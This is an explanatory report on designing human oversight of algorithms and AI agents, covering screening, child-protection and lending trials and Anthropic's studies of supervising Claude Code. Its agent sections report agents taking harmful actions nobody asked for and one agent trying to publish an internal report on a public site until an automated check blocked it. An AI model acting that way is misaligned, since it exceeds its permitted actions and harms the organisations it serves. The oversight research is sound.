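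Screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even at the favourable end of the margin of error, there would have been only about 33 fewer. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening round, or might never have caused harm. But most of the extra cancers were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, which doctors generally want to find early, and the trial found no increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer. It will take longer to establish whether earlier treatment saved lives.

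The trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. A hospital with different equipment or less experienced staff should check its own results.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how other hospitals combined radiologists and AI differently in the ScreenTrustCAD study. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the scan to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This also improved on conventional reading, and it kept the radiologists' judgement independent of the AI's. But every scan still needed two readers, so a programme short of radiologists may prefer MASAI's arrangement.

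### A risk score for child-protection teams

In MASAI, the AI determined how many people would read a scan. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports the results of a Colorado trial in which an algorithm gave people one more piece of information but the process otherwise stayed the same.

Teams of about five social workers in one large county meet on weekday mornings to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and they choose about 30 per cent. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly selected households for which the teams could consult a risk score, and 4,681 children took part. The score ran from 1 to 20 and reflected the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and left out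 the new allegation. Someone read the allegation aloud before anyone opened the score, and the team was free to ignore the score.

Children whose teams had the score went on to have 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a difference that chance would produce about 7 times in 100. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a drop that chance would produce about 5 times in 100. The share of children with extremely high values on the index fell from 1.5 to about 0.6 per cent.

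The teams achieved this by choosing differently among families with similar scores, not by investigating more families or more of those with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards than the equivalent children in the other group, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. When they investigated, they found injuries on about 11 per cent of children, up from 6 per cent.

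The teams' notes suggest how this happened. When the score was available, workers were 7 per cent more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 6.5 per cent more likely to use words about urgency, the past or recent change. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them ask whether the new allegation meant something had changed. The benefit was almost entirely in complex cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

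Forcing the teams to follow the score would probably have added little. Without the score, uninvestigated children with a risk of 20 later suffered harm nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average. With the score, it was only about 0.1 above, so the teams had already found many of the children whom a mandatory rule would have caught. Grimon and Mills also estimated how the algorithm would have done alone. Under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, people with the score still did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

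The trial's evidence is good but not overwhelming. The researchers named the six kinds of hospital visit in advance, but chose later how to combine them and how to measure extreme harm. They found no clear change in repeat reports to the agency or in foster placements. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly statistically significant narrowing of gaps in harm between groups of children. After the researchers corrected a software error, the estimated gaps still narrowed by half or more, but chance could explain the narrowing.

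*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, covering 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records. Children at the highest predicted risk received more services and more often went into foster care, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The trial found no evidence that racial disparities grew. The score seems to have drawn attention to the children it ranked highest, while in Colorado it mainly helped teams use information it left out. An agency can't assume its own staff will respond in either way, which is a reason to run a local trial.

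Colorado's results also differ from those of the bail judges, most of whom did worse than their tool. The social workers had information that they knew the algorithm lacked, and they had practised on examples. In one example, a child had no history but there was a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the law requires the agency to investigate whatever the score. The social workers also decided in groups. The trial did not vary these features separately, so nobody knows which mattered most.

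### Learning to defer

A more ambitious redesign lets a model choose which cases to pass to a person. Many organisations send people the cases on which the model is least confident. This is sensible only if people do better on those cases, and some cases are hard for everyone. Learning to defer compares the two directly. For a case x, let m(x) be the chance that the model is right and h(x) the chance that the person is right. The rule that Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) set out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* is then:

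pass the case to the person if h(x) ≥ m(x)

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications of three kinds.

| Applicants | Number | Model is right | Officer is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried employees | 700 | 96% | 90% | Model |
| Established self-employed people | 200 | 75% | 85% | Officer |
| New businesses | 100 | 60% | 55% | Model |

The model alone would make 118 errors and the officer alone 145. Under the rule, they make 98 together. Suppose the officer has time for only 100 files. If the bank sends the 100 on which the model is least confident, which come from new businesses, the total rises to 123 errors, more than the model would make alone. If it sends 100 files from self-employed applicants instead, the total is 108.

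To use the rule, the bank has to estimate h(x), so it needs past cases with both the officer's own decision and the true outcome. It should also take the officer's time into account. If c is the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error, the rule becomes:

pass the case to the person if h(x) − m(x) > c

In some of its simulations, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) counts a consultation as a tenth of an error. By that measure, the officer's ten-percentage-point advantage on self-employed applicants would only just offset the penalty for the review.

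The officer's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent in the late morning. If the loan officer's accuracy on self-employed applicants fell by the same 11 points, from 85 to 74 per cent, the model would be slightly more accurate and should decide those applications until the officer has rested. The system that Mou and colleagues propose tracks whether the person's recent decisions were right and adjusts what it sends them. A bank would struggle to provide that feedback because it can't tell within a few hours whether a loan was good.

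Each case a person reviews can also make them worse at the next. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person whose performance improves over the first cases and then declines as the workload grows and they tire. The system learns to pass on the cases where the person's effort will help most, within a set limit on reviews. Late in a session, it may therefore decide a hard case itself that it would have passed to the person earlier.

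*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) also accounts for waiting time, which depends on how many cases are already in line. If officers can review 40 files a day and the model sends 50, the backlog after 20 working days is 200 files, or a week's work. In the example, all of that delay falls on self-employed people, so the bank may have replaced one kind of unfairness with another.

Zhang and colleagues and Mou and colleagues both report better accuracy than earlier methods, but they tested their systems on simulated people. Some of Mou and colleagues' simulations were based on the accuracy of real image labellers, but they did not capture how officers might resent getting only the difficult files or lose touch with ordinary ones. MASAI is better evidence that sorting works in practice, although it used a simpler rule based on risk and a person still read every scan. A supervisor who lets a model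 decide some cases alone should still have people check a random sample of them.

### Known test cases in live work

Inserting cases with known answers into normal work can provide some of the missing feedback. Many airports have long done this with threat image projection, because their security staff search X-ray images for weapons that almost never appear. The system inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-rays of 1 to 4 per cent of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. The system records each screener's hit rate.

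Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to find out how many tests it takes before differences in hit rates mostly reflect differences between screeners and not luck. With about 100 tests per screener, 70 per cent of the variation reflected real differences, which was enough for a rough comparison. Reaching 80 per cent took an average of 214 tests, and 90 per cent took 481. They recommend reaching at least 80 per cent before a score affects someone's job.

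The hit rates also predicted who would find real prohibited items that undercover testers tried to carry through security. When a screener's hit rate was one standard deviation higher, the odds of finding the item were nearly 50 per cent higher. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items than of the fakes, so a 90 per cent hit rate on fakes does not mean that a screener would catch 90 per cent of real items.

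Test cases can also show when attention fades. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which hit rates under heavy workload began to fall after ten minutes, at first by 2 per cent and then faster. Employers can use such results to decide when people should change tasks. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes.

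Airports also hope the fakes keep people alert by making threats less rare and giving regular feedback. This is plausible, but the airport data cannot confirm it because no comparison group worked without fakes.

Seeding takes up staff time, and staff may also learn to recognise the fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to the rest of the tray. The effect was small. Without the badly aligned items, screeners would have missed an estimated 12.8 per cent of the fakes instead of 11.7 per cent. Familiarity with the images may matter more over time. Hit rates rose during the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, and they could not tell whether screeners had improved or had seen the images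 before. As most scores approached the maximum, it took about twice as many tests to tell screeners apart.

More dangerously, a screener might find something suspicious, learn that it is not a test, and assume that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping undercover tests as well. Their data also did not include false alarms, so a screener who flagged nearly everything would have looked excellent. Adding prepared images of harmless bags would fix this.

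A bank could mix old applications with known outcomes into its loan officers' files, including some that the model scored correctly and some that it scored wrongly. If an officer reads 200 files a week and 2 per cent are tests with a planted error, 100 tests take 25 weeks, and the 214 needed for a firmer judgement take about a year. The bank must also make sure that no test file leads to a real letter or loan, and remove all test files from its statistics before using those figures to check for bias or retrain the model.

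### Redesigning a lending process step by step

Suppose a bank finds that over six months it wrongly refused 800 of 8,000 creditworthy applicants in group A (10 per cent) and 360 of 2,000 in group B (18 per cent). It estimated these figures from loans that other lenders made to people it had refused, and from small loans to a random sample of refused applicants. The table suggests how to divide the work. The law may require other approvals, and in a small bank one person may hold several of these posts.

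| Step | Skills | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | Statistics, and knowledge of how staff record applications | The data protection officer, for any use of sensitive data |
| Choose a lever | Lending experience, process design, discrimination law | The head of lending and the compliance officer |
| Pilot | Designing a fair comparison, training staff | The credit risk committee, which also fixes the test of success |
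| Measure | Statistics, and willingness to report bad news | An analyst from outside the lending team |
| Keep or reverse | Weighing harms to different people, explaining the decision | The credit risk committee, though the supervisor can suspend the pilot alone |

To find out where the wrongful refusals arise, the supervisor splits them by the model's recommendation, the officer's decision, the stated reason and the length of the applicant's credit history. Most of group B's excess wrongful refusals involve people with less than two years of credit history whose scores fall just below the cut-off. The model treats a short record much like a bad one. Officers see the score before they open the file and nearly always agree with it.

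The supervisor then has to choose a remedy that fits this cause. A lower cut-off for group B would be quick, but it would treat people differently because of their group, which may be illegal, and it would not help anyone in group A with the same problem. Training officers about bias would not add information to the files. The supervisor instead proposes that, for anyone with a short history and a score just below the cut-off, an officer should look at rent and utility payments and record a decision before seeing the score. As in MASAI, the pilot will test the changes together, so it won't show whether the new information or the blind first judgement caused any improvement.

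About 1,000 files qualify in six months. The bank randomly sends 500 through the new process and 500 through the old one. Before the pilot starts, the committee writes down that it will keep the change only if at least 80 per cent of the new borrowers repay and the gap between the groups narrows by at least 4 percentage points. It also sets a stopping rule, under which the supervisor suspends the pilot if more than 20 of the first 100 borrowers miss two payments in a row.

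The main results arrive a year after the last loan. Under the old process, officers approved 20 of the 500 applicants, and 18 repaid. Under the new one, they approved 220, and 194 repaid, or 88 per cent. The true repayment rate could plausibly be between 83 and 92 per cent, which is above the committee's minimum. The new process therefore produced 176 more good loans, 80 in group B and 96 in group A. Applied to all 1,000 files, it would cut wrongful refusals from 18 to 10 per cent in group B and from 10 to 7.6 per cent in group A, narrowing the gap from 8 percentage points to 2.4.

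The analyst also counts the drawbacks of the change. In the pilot, 26 borrowers failed to repay, compared with 2 under the old process, and some of them may be worse off than if the bank had refused them. If most of these borrowers were in group B, the committee would need to know that before deciding. Reviewing all 1,000 files at half an hour each would take 500 hours every six months, or about half of one officer's working time.

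On these figures the committee should keep the new process. If only 70 per cent had repaid, it should go back to the old one and let the supervisor try something else, such as showing officers the payment records together with the score. Going back is easy only if the bank has kept the old settings and told staff from the start that the change might be temporary. If the bank keeps the new process, it should offer a fresh review to the 480 people in the comparison group whom it refused under rules it now knows to be worse.

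## Usage logs and interviews: supervising AI agents at work

A loan officer in the bank's pilot received one file and made one decision about it. An AI agent's work is harder to divide this way. If the bank asks an agent to change the software that calculates repayments, the agent may read the existing code, edit several files, run tests and try to fix whatever fails, taking forty steps before reporting that it has finished. The employee in charge can approve every step, watch and interrupt, or wait for the result.

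Most of the detailed evidence on what people choose comes from Anthropic, which sells such agents and benefits when customers trust them with more work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that researchers told the Guardian they doubted the motives and framing of one of these studies, which came out shortly before an expected stock market listing. However, few outsiders can see millions of sessions, so there are few alternatives to the company's figures.

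There is much less independent research. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites two outside studies from 2025. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that the agents companies use tend to be simple and to work under human supervision. Sarkar found that experienced developers were more likely than others to accept code written by an agent. They may have given better instructions, or they may have checked the code less.

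### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

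A typical session had about four rounds, each starting with an instruction from the person. One instruction set off around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. At 250 words a minute, reading the output of four such rounds would take 38 minutes. The person therefore has to judge about forty actions, most of which they did not choose, and has a good reason not to read all the output.

The model also rated how expert each person seemed at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to check, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. Job titles did not affect the rating. An accountant who has never used Python would count as an expert if they specified the reconciliation rules a script must enforce and caught the case it got wrong at month-end.

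Sessions with a novice reached "verified success" 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people of intermediate skill or above. Verified success means that the person seemed to achieve their aim and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. The gap remained when the researchers compared sessions that matched in kind of work, estimated value, subject and month. Novices also gave up more easily when a session ran into trouble. Of their troubled sessions, 19 per cent ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of everyone else's.

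Most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate. In sessions that produced code, people outside software jobs reached verified success 29 per cent of the time, close to the 34 per cent for people in software jobs. A bank could therefore reasonably consider having a lending specialist direct the agent that changes its repayment software. It would still want a programmer to check the code for security holes, which the specialist might not recognise and the tests might not cover.

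These ratings are partly circular because a model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a session that went well may have made the person look more expert. Verified success also understates how often people got what they wanted, because many sessions leave no hard evidence of success or failure. By a looser standard, novices at least partly succeeded in 77 per cent of sessions, compared with 91 to 92 per cent for people of intermediate skill or above.

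### From approving to interrupting

During the period that the autonomy study covers, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in around 9 per cent. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work between instructions.)

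Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Someone who approves every step seldom needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users have moved from acting as a gate to acting as a switch. The Decoder is more sceptical, noting that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. If a session has four turns and interruptions are independent, the chance of at least one interruption would rise from 19 to 31 per cent, so most sessions would still run without any.

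The change may also partly reflect which users stayed. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so reaching 750 sessions meant starting about five a day. Heavy users may have worked differently from the beginning. They may also have attempted harder tasks, which need more human input.

People often interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent were to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the person had enough help to carry on alone. If the 32 per cent share also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about 3 per cent of turns.

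The agent also stops on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches. It asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Stopping to ask helps a supervisor who is managing several agents at once, but the supervisor still has to watch them, because an agent that has confidently misunderstood the task has no reason to ask. Anthropic acknowledges that its agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

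People supervise agents step by step least often on the most complex work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as involving a person when none was involved.

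### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that constant requests for permission lead to approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. Users are willing to object, but they do so far more often when asked about what they want than when asked about a single command.

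Most commands are safe, so the 97 per cent figure does not prove that people have stopped reading the requests. To test whether they still read them, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers did programming work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one.

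| | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Automated check | 937 (89%) |
| Both | 137 |
| Neither | 110 |

The automated check, called auto mode, is a model that examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

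Fatigue can explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, but not why testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands early on. They may not have recognised the danger, or they may have brought a habit of clicking through prompts from their normal work. They also had none of their own code at risk, so developers working on a live system might be more careful.

Having a person review the commands that passed the automated check would have added very little. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of them (5 per cent). Their overall refusal rate was higher, at 13.6 per cent, which suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to spot. With only six refusals, though, the difference could be partly luck.

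Anthropic did not report how many safe commands the testers or the check stopped in this experiment, so the results aren't enough to calculate the sensitivity of either in signal detection terms. The live figures allow a rough estimate of what users' refusals achieve. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous. Users refuse 300 of every 10,000 requests, and if they spot danger as well as the testers did, only one or two of those refusals stop a dangerous command. The other refusals may still be useful, for example when the user has thought of a better approach.

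Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. About 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting records from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

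People also find ways to avoid permission requests when there are too many. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks, and about half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that let certain commands run without approval. So a manager who orders staff to approve every action may get less supervision than expected. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

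### What each method catches and misses

The choice of method depends on the kind of mistake the supervisor most wants to prevent. The table uses the agent that is changing the bank's repayment software as its example.

| Method | Can catch | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A harmful command before it runs, such as deleting live loan records | A bad plan made of harmless steps, or one harmful command among dozens of routine ones |
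| Approving the plan | A misunderstanding, such as applying a new rate to old loans | Anything the agent later does differently |
| Watching and interrupting | An agent that has strayed from the task or keeps repeating a failed fix | Harm that takes only a second, or that the screen does not show |
| Reviewing the finished work | Faults that tests or a careful reader can find | Harm done along the way, such as a wrong letter to customers |

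In one case at Anthropic, an agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive and failed. It then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked it. Without that check, someone who was only watching the agent might not have understood what was happening until the report was public. A permission request would have reached them before then, but it would have helped only if they still read such requests.

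A sensible compromise is for agents to ask for approval only when a mistake would be hard to undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions taken by its customers' agents appear irreversible. If the same share applied to programming sessions of forty actions, a person would get about one request every three sessions, instead of forty per session, and would have time to read it properly. They could spend the rest of their time on the plan and the tests, and occasionally interrupt the agent.

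Anthropic argues that laws should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells agents that can work for hours, but its experiment supports the claim that step-by-step approval catches few problems. The evidence that monitoring catches more is much weaker, because none of these studies planted faults and counted how many of them people noticed while watching an agent.

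Monitoring may also work less well outside programming. Developers can run an agent's code and see whether it passes the tests. A lawyer checking whether an agent has read a contract correctly may have to read the contract too, which removes much of the benefit of using the agent.

### A company with more agent hours than staff hours

In October 2026 Anthropic published *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of its own employees, who probably rely on agents more than the staff of almost any other company. The study draws on employment records, usage logs, calendars, internal messages and the scorecards that hiring managers fill in after interviews. It also included 17 long interviews, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report by 华尔街见闻. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour that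 employees worked.

Agents spent about 80 per cent of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for human input, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer who writes about safety points out that the study does not examine whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A hurried approval can do much more harm than an idle agent, so a supervisor should not treat waiting time as waste.

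Nobody could read everything the agents write. Reading it all would take non-technical employees about half the working week. Hochstein gives the estimates for individual departments.

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through about 9 per cent of the output. Supervisors in that position have to choose what to read, and the agents give little help. One engineer compared them to children who demand help as urgently for a juice box as for a bleeding finger. Hochstein thinks this happens because the agents have a poor idea of what the person is doing and what else needs attention.

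Employees have responded by managing the agents in bulk, which the study calls "meta-work". They build tools that show what the agents are doing, have one agent sort requests from other agents, and review the agents' performance. The share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to this work rose from 10 to 22 per cent. (Bot Mutiny describes the 22 per cent as a share of employees' time, which is a different measure.) Much of this work is system-level oversight, although the people doing it may not officially be supervisors.

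Engineers also produced about five times as many code changes as they had several months earlier. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, adds that colleagues deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code written by people. This is somewhat reassuring, but if engineers read a smaller share of the agents' code, they could miss more faults in it and still reverse it at the same rate.

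Anthropic has also changed whom it hires. Junior employees fell from 27 to 9 per cent of new technical hires, and from 21 to 14 per cent of technical staff. The company roughly tripled in size over the year, so the number of technical jobs still grew. In an internal survey in April, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they had reduced hiring because of AI.

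Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical expertise in a particular area. Expertise did make sessions more successful, but most of the benefit came from reaching an intermediate level, which nearly all of Anthropic's technical applicants have presumably done. Managers may therefore be looking for qualities that still distinguish these applicants from one another. Hochstein doubts that the company has separate interviews for judgement and autonomy, and suspects that it tries to infer them from the usual coding and design tests. He also asks where future senior engineers will come from if companies stop hiring juniors.

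One fast-growing AI company is a poor guide to what will happen at a bank, particularly when an employee there describes constant pressure to use the company's product for everything. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on a broader sample of 66 interviews at 58 companies. Interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs around it. All 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, so the interviews provide little evidence about organisations that tried agents and gave up.

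### What the work is like

Supervisors also need a reason to keep paying attention. In the 2025 workshops on AI marking by Faas and colleagues, participants found some approaches more satisfying than checking every answer. Some used what they had learned about the AI's weaknesses to look for marks it should not have given. Others concentrated on borderline cases, or on tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark. Looking for undeserved marks is probably the most useful approach, because students rarely complain about them. Choosing the enjoyable tests may keep a supervisor motivated, but it leaves the difficult ones unread.

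The participants wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its decisions, contact with other supervisors and to feel that they were contributing. Faas and colleagues used these findings and earlier research on job design to derive five qualities of good oversight work. It should be stimulating, let people master it, leave them some autonomy, connect them with others and make tolerable demands.

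A longer study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight tutors for three months as they supervised an AI assistant on a university statistics course. The assistant helped 159 students with their exercises. Each tutor reviewed at least five anonymous conversations a week and commented on the assistant's behaviour. The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

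The tutors mostly found the work tolerable and felt free to do it in their own way. They disliked how repetitive it was, could not tell whether their comments changed anything, and felt cut off from the students and from one another. They had reason to doubt their influence, because the team used their comments to update the assistant only once during the study. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect students.

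The researchers then added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the work more stimulating, and a sharing feature, which gave them a sense of community. The tutors were still unsure whether they were making a difference. Software cannot show the effect of a comment before anyone has acted on it, so the organisation has to act on the comments and tell the supervisors what changed.

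A study of eight tutors on one course can't show how common these problems are. Five conversations a week is also a light load, and people who review agent logs all day might find the work much less tolerable. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues mention two other studies of people at work. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers who oversee software agents, and Ehsan and colleagues ran a year-long study in radiation oncology. Both studies mainly describe how such work can erode people's skill and autonomy.

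Some supervisors enjoy the work. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, tutors supervised an AI tutor called LearnLM and approved the vast majority of what it wrote. Three of them said in interviews that supervising such good teaching had helped them develop professionally. They were helping students in live sessions, so they may have had a much clearer idea of their purpose than the statistics tutors.

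People who direct agents for their own purposes may feel differently again. A survey that Anthropic (2026) linked to usage data found that those who automated the most expected AI to take over more of their tasks, yet were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and sense of meaning. This may be because optimists automate more. In an earlier study of Anthropic staff, some complained of isolation, saying they had fewer chances to mentor and collaborate because colleagues now took their questions to the AI first.

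### What usage logs cannot show

A log can show that a developer interrupted an agent after three minutes and told it to try something else, but not whether the developer was right to do so, because nobody knows what the agent would have produced otherwise. Logs also cannot show what people missed. If an agent introduces a fault that causes trouble six weeks later, the original session may look like a success, with passing tests and a satisfied user.

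Anthropic acknowledges much of this. Its researchers cannot tell whether anyone used the code from a session, and privacy rules prevent them from reading sessions, so they rely on a model's classifications. They may also underestimate supervision, since a customer's staff could review an agent's work later without the review appearing in Anthropic's records. *AI Agent Autonomy* can follow the work beyond the session because it combines Claude Code logs with records from GitHub, where developers store and review code. However, the GitHub records it uses measure productivity, not faults.

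An employer can find out more by checking a random sample of its own sessions. Suppose a bank's developers stop 30 serious faults in a month by interrupting agents, and let another 1,000 sessions run without interruption. Engineers re-examine 100 of those 1,000 and find serious faults in 4. The best estimate is that the developers missed 40 faults and so caught 30 of about 70, a hit rate of 43 per cent. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 73 per cent. The engineers could also check whether the interruptions were justified by letting some of the interrupted agents finish their original work in a copy of the system, where a mistake would do no harm.
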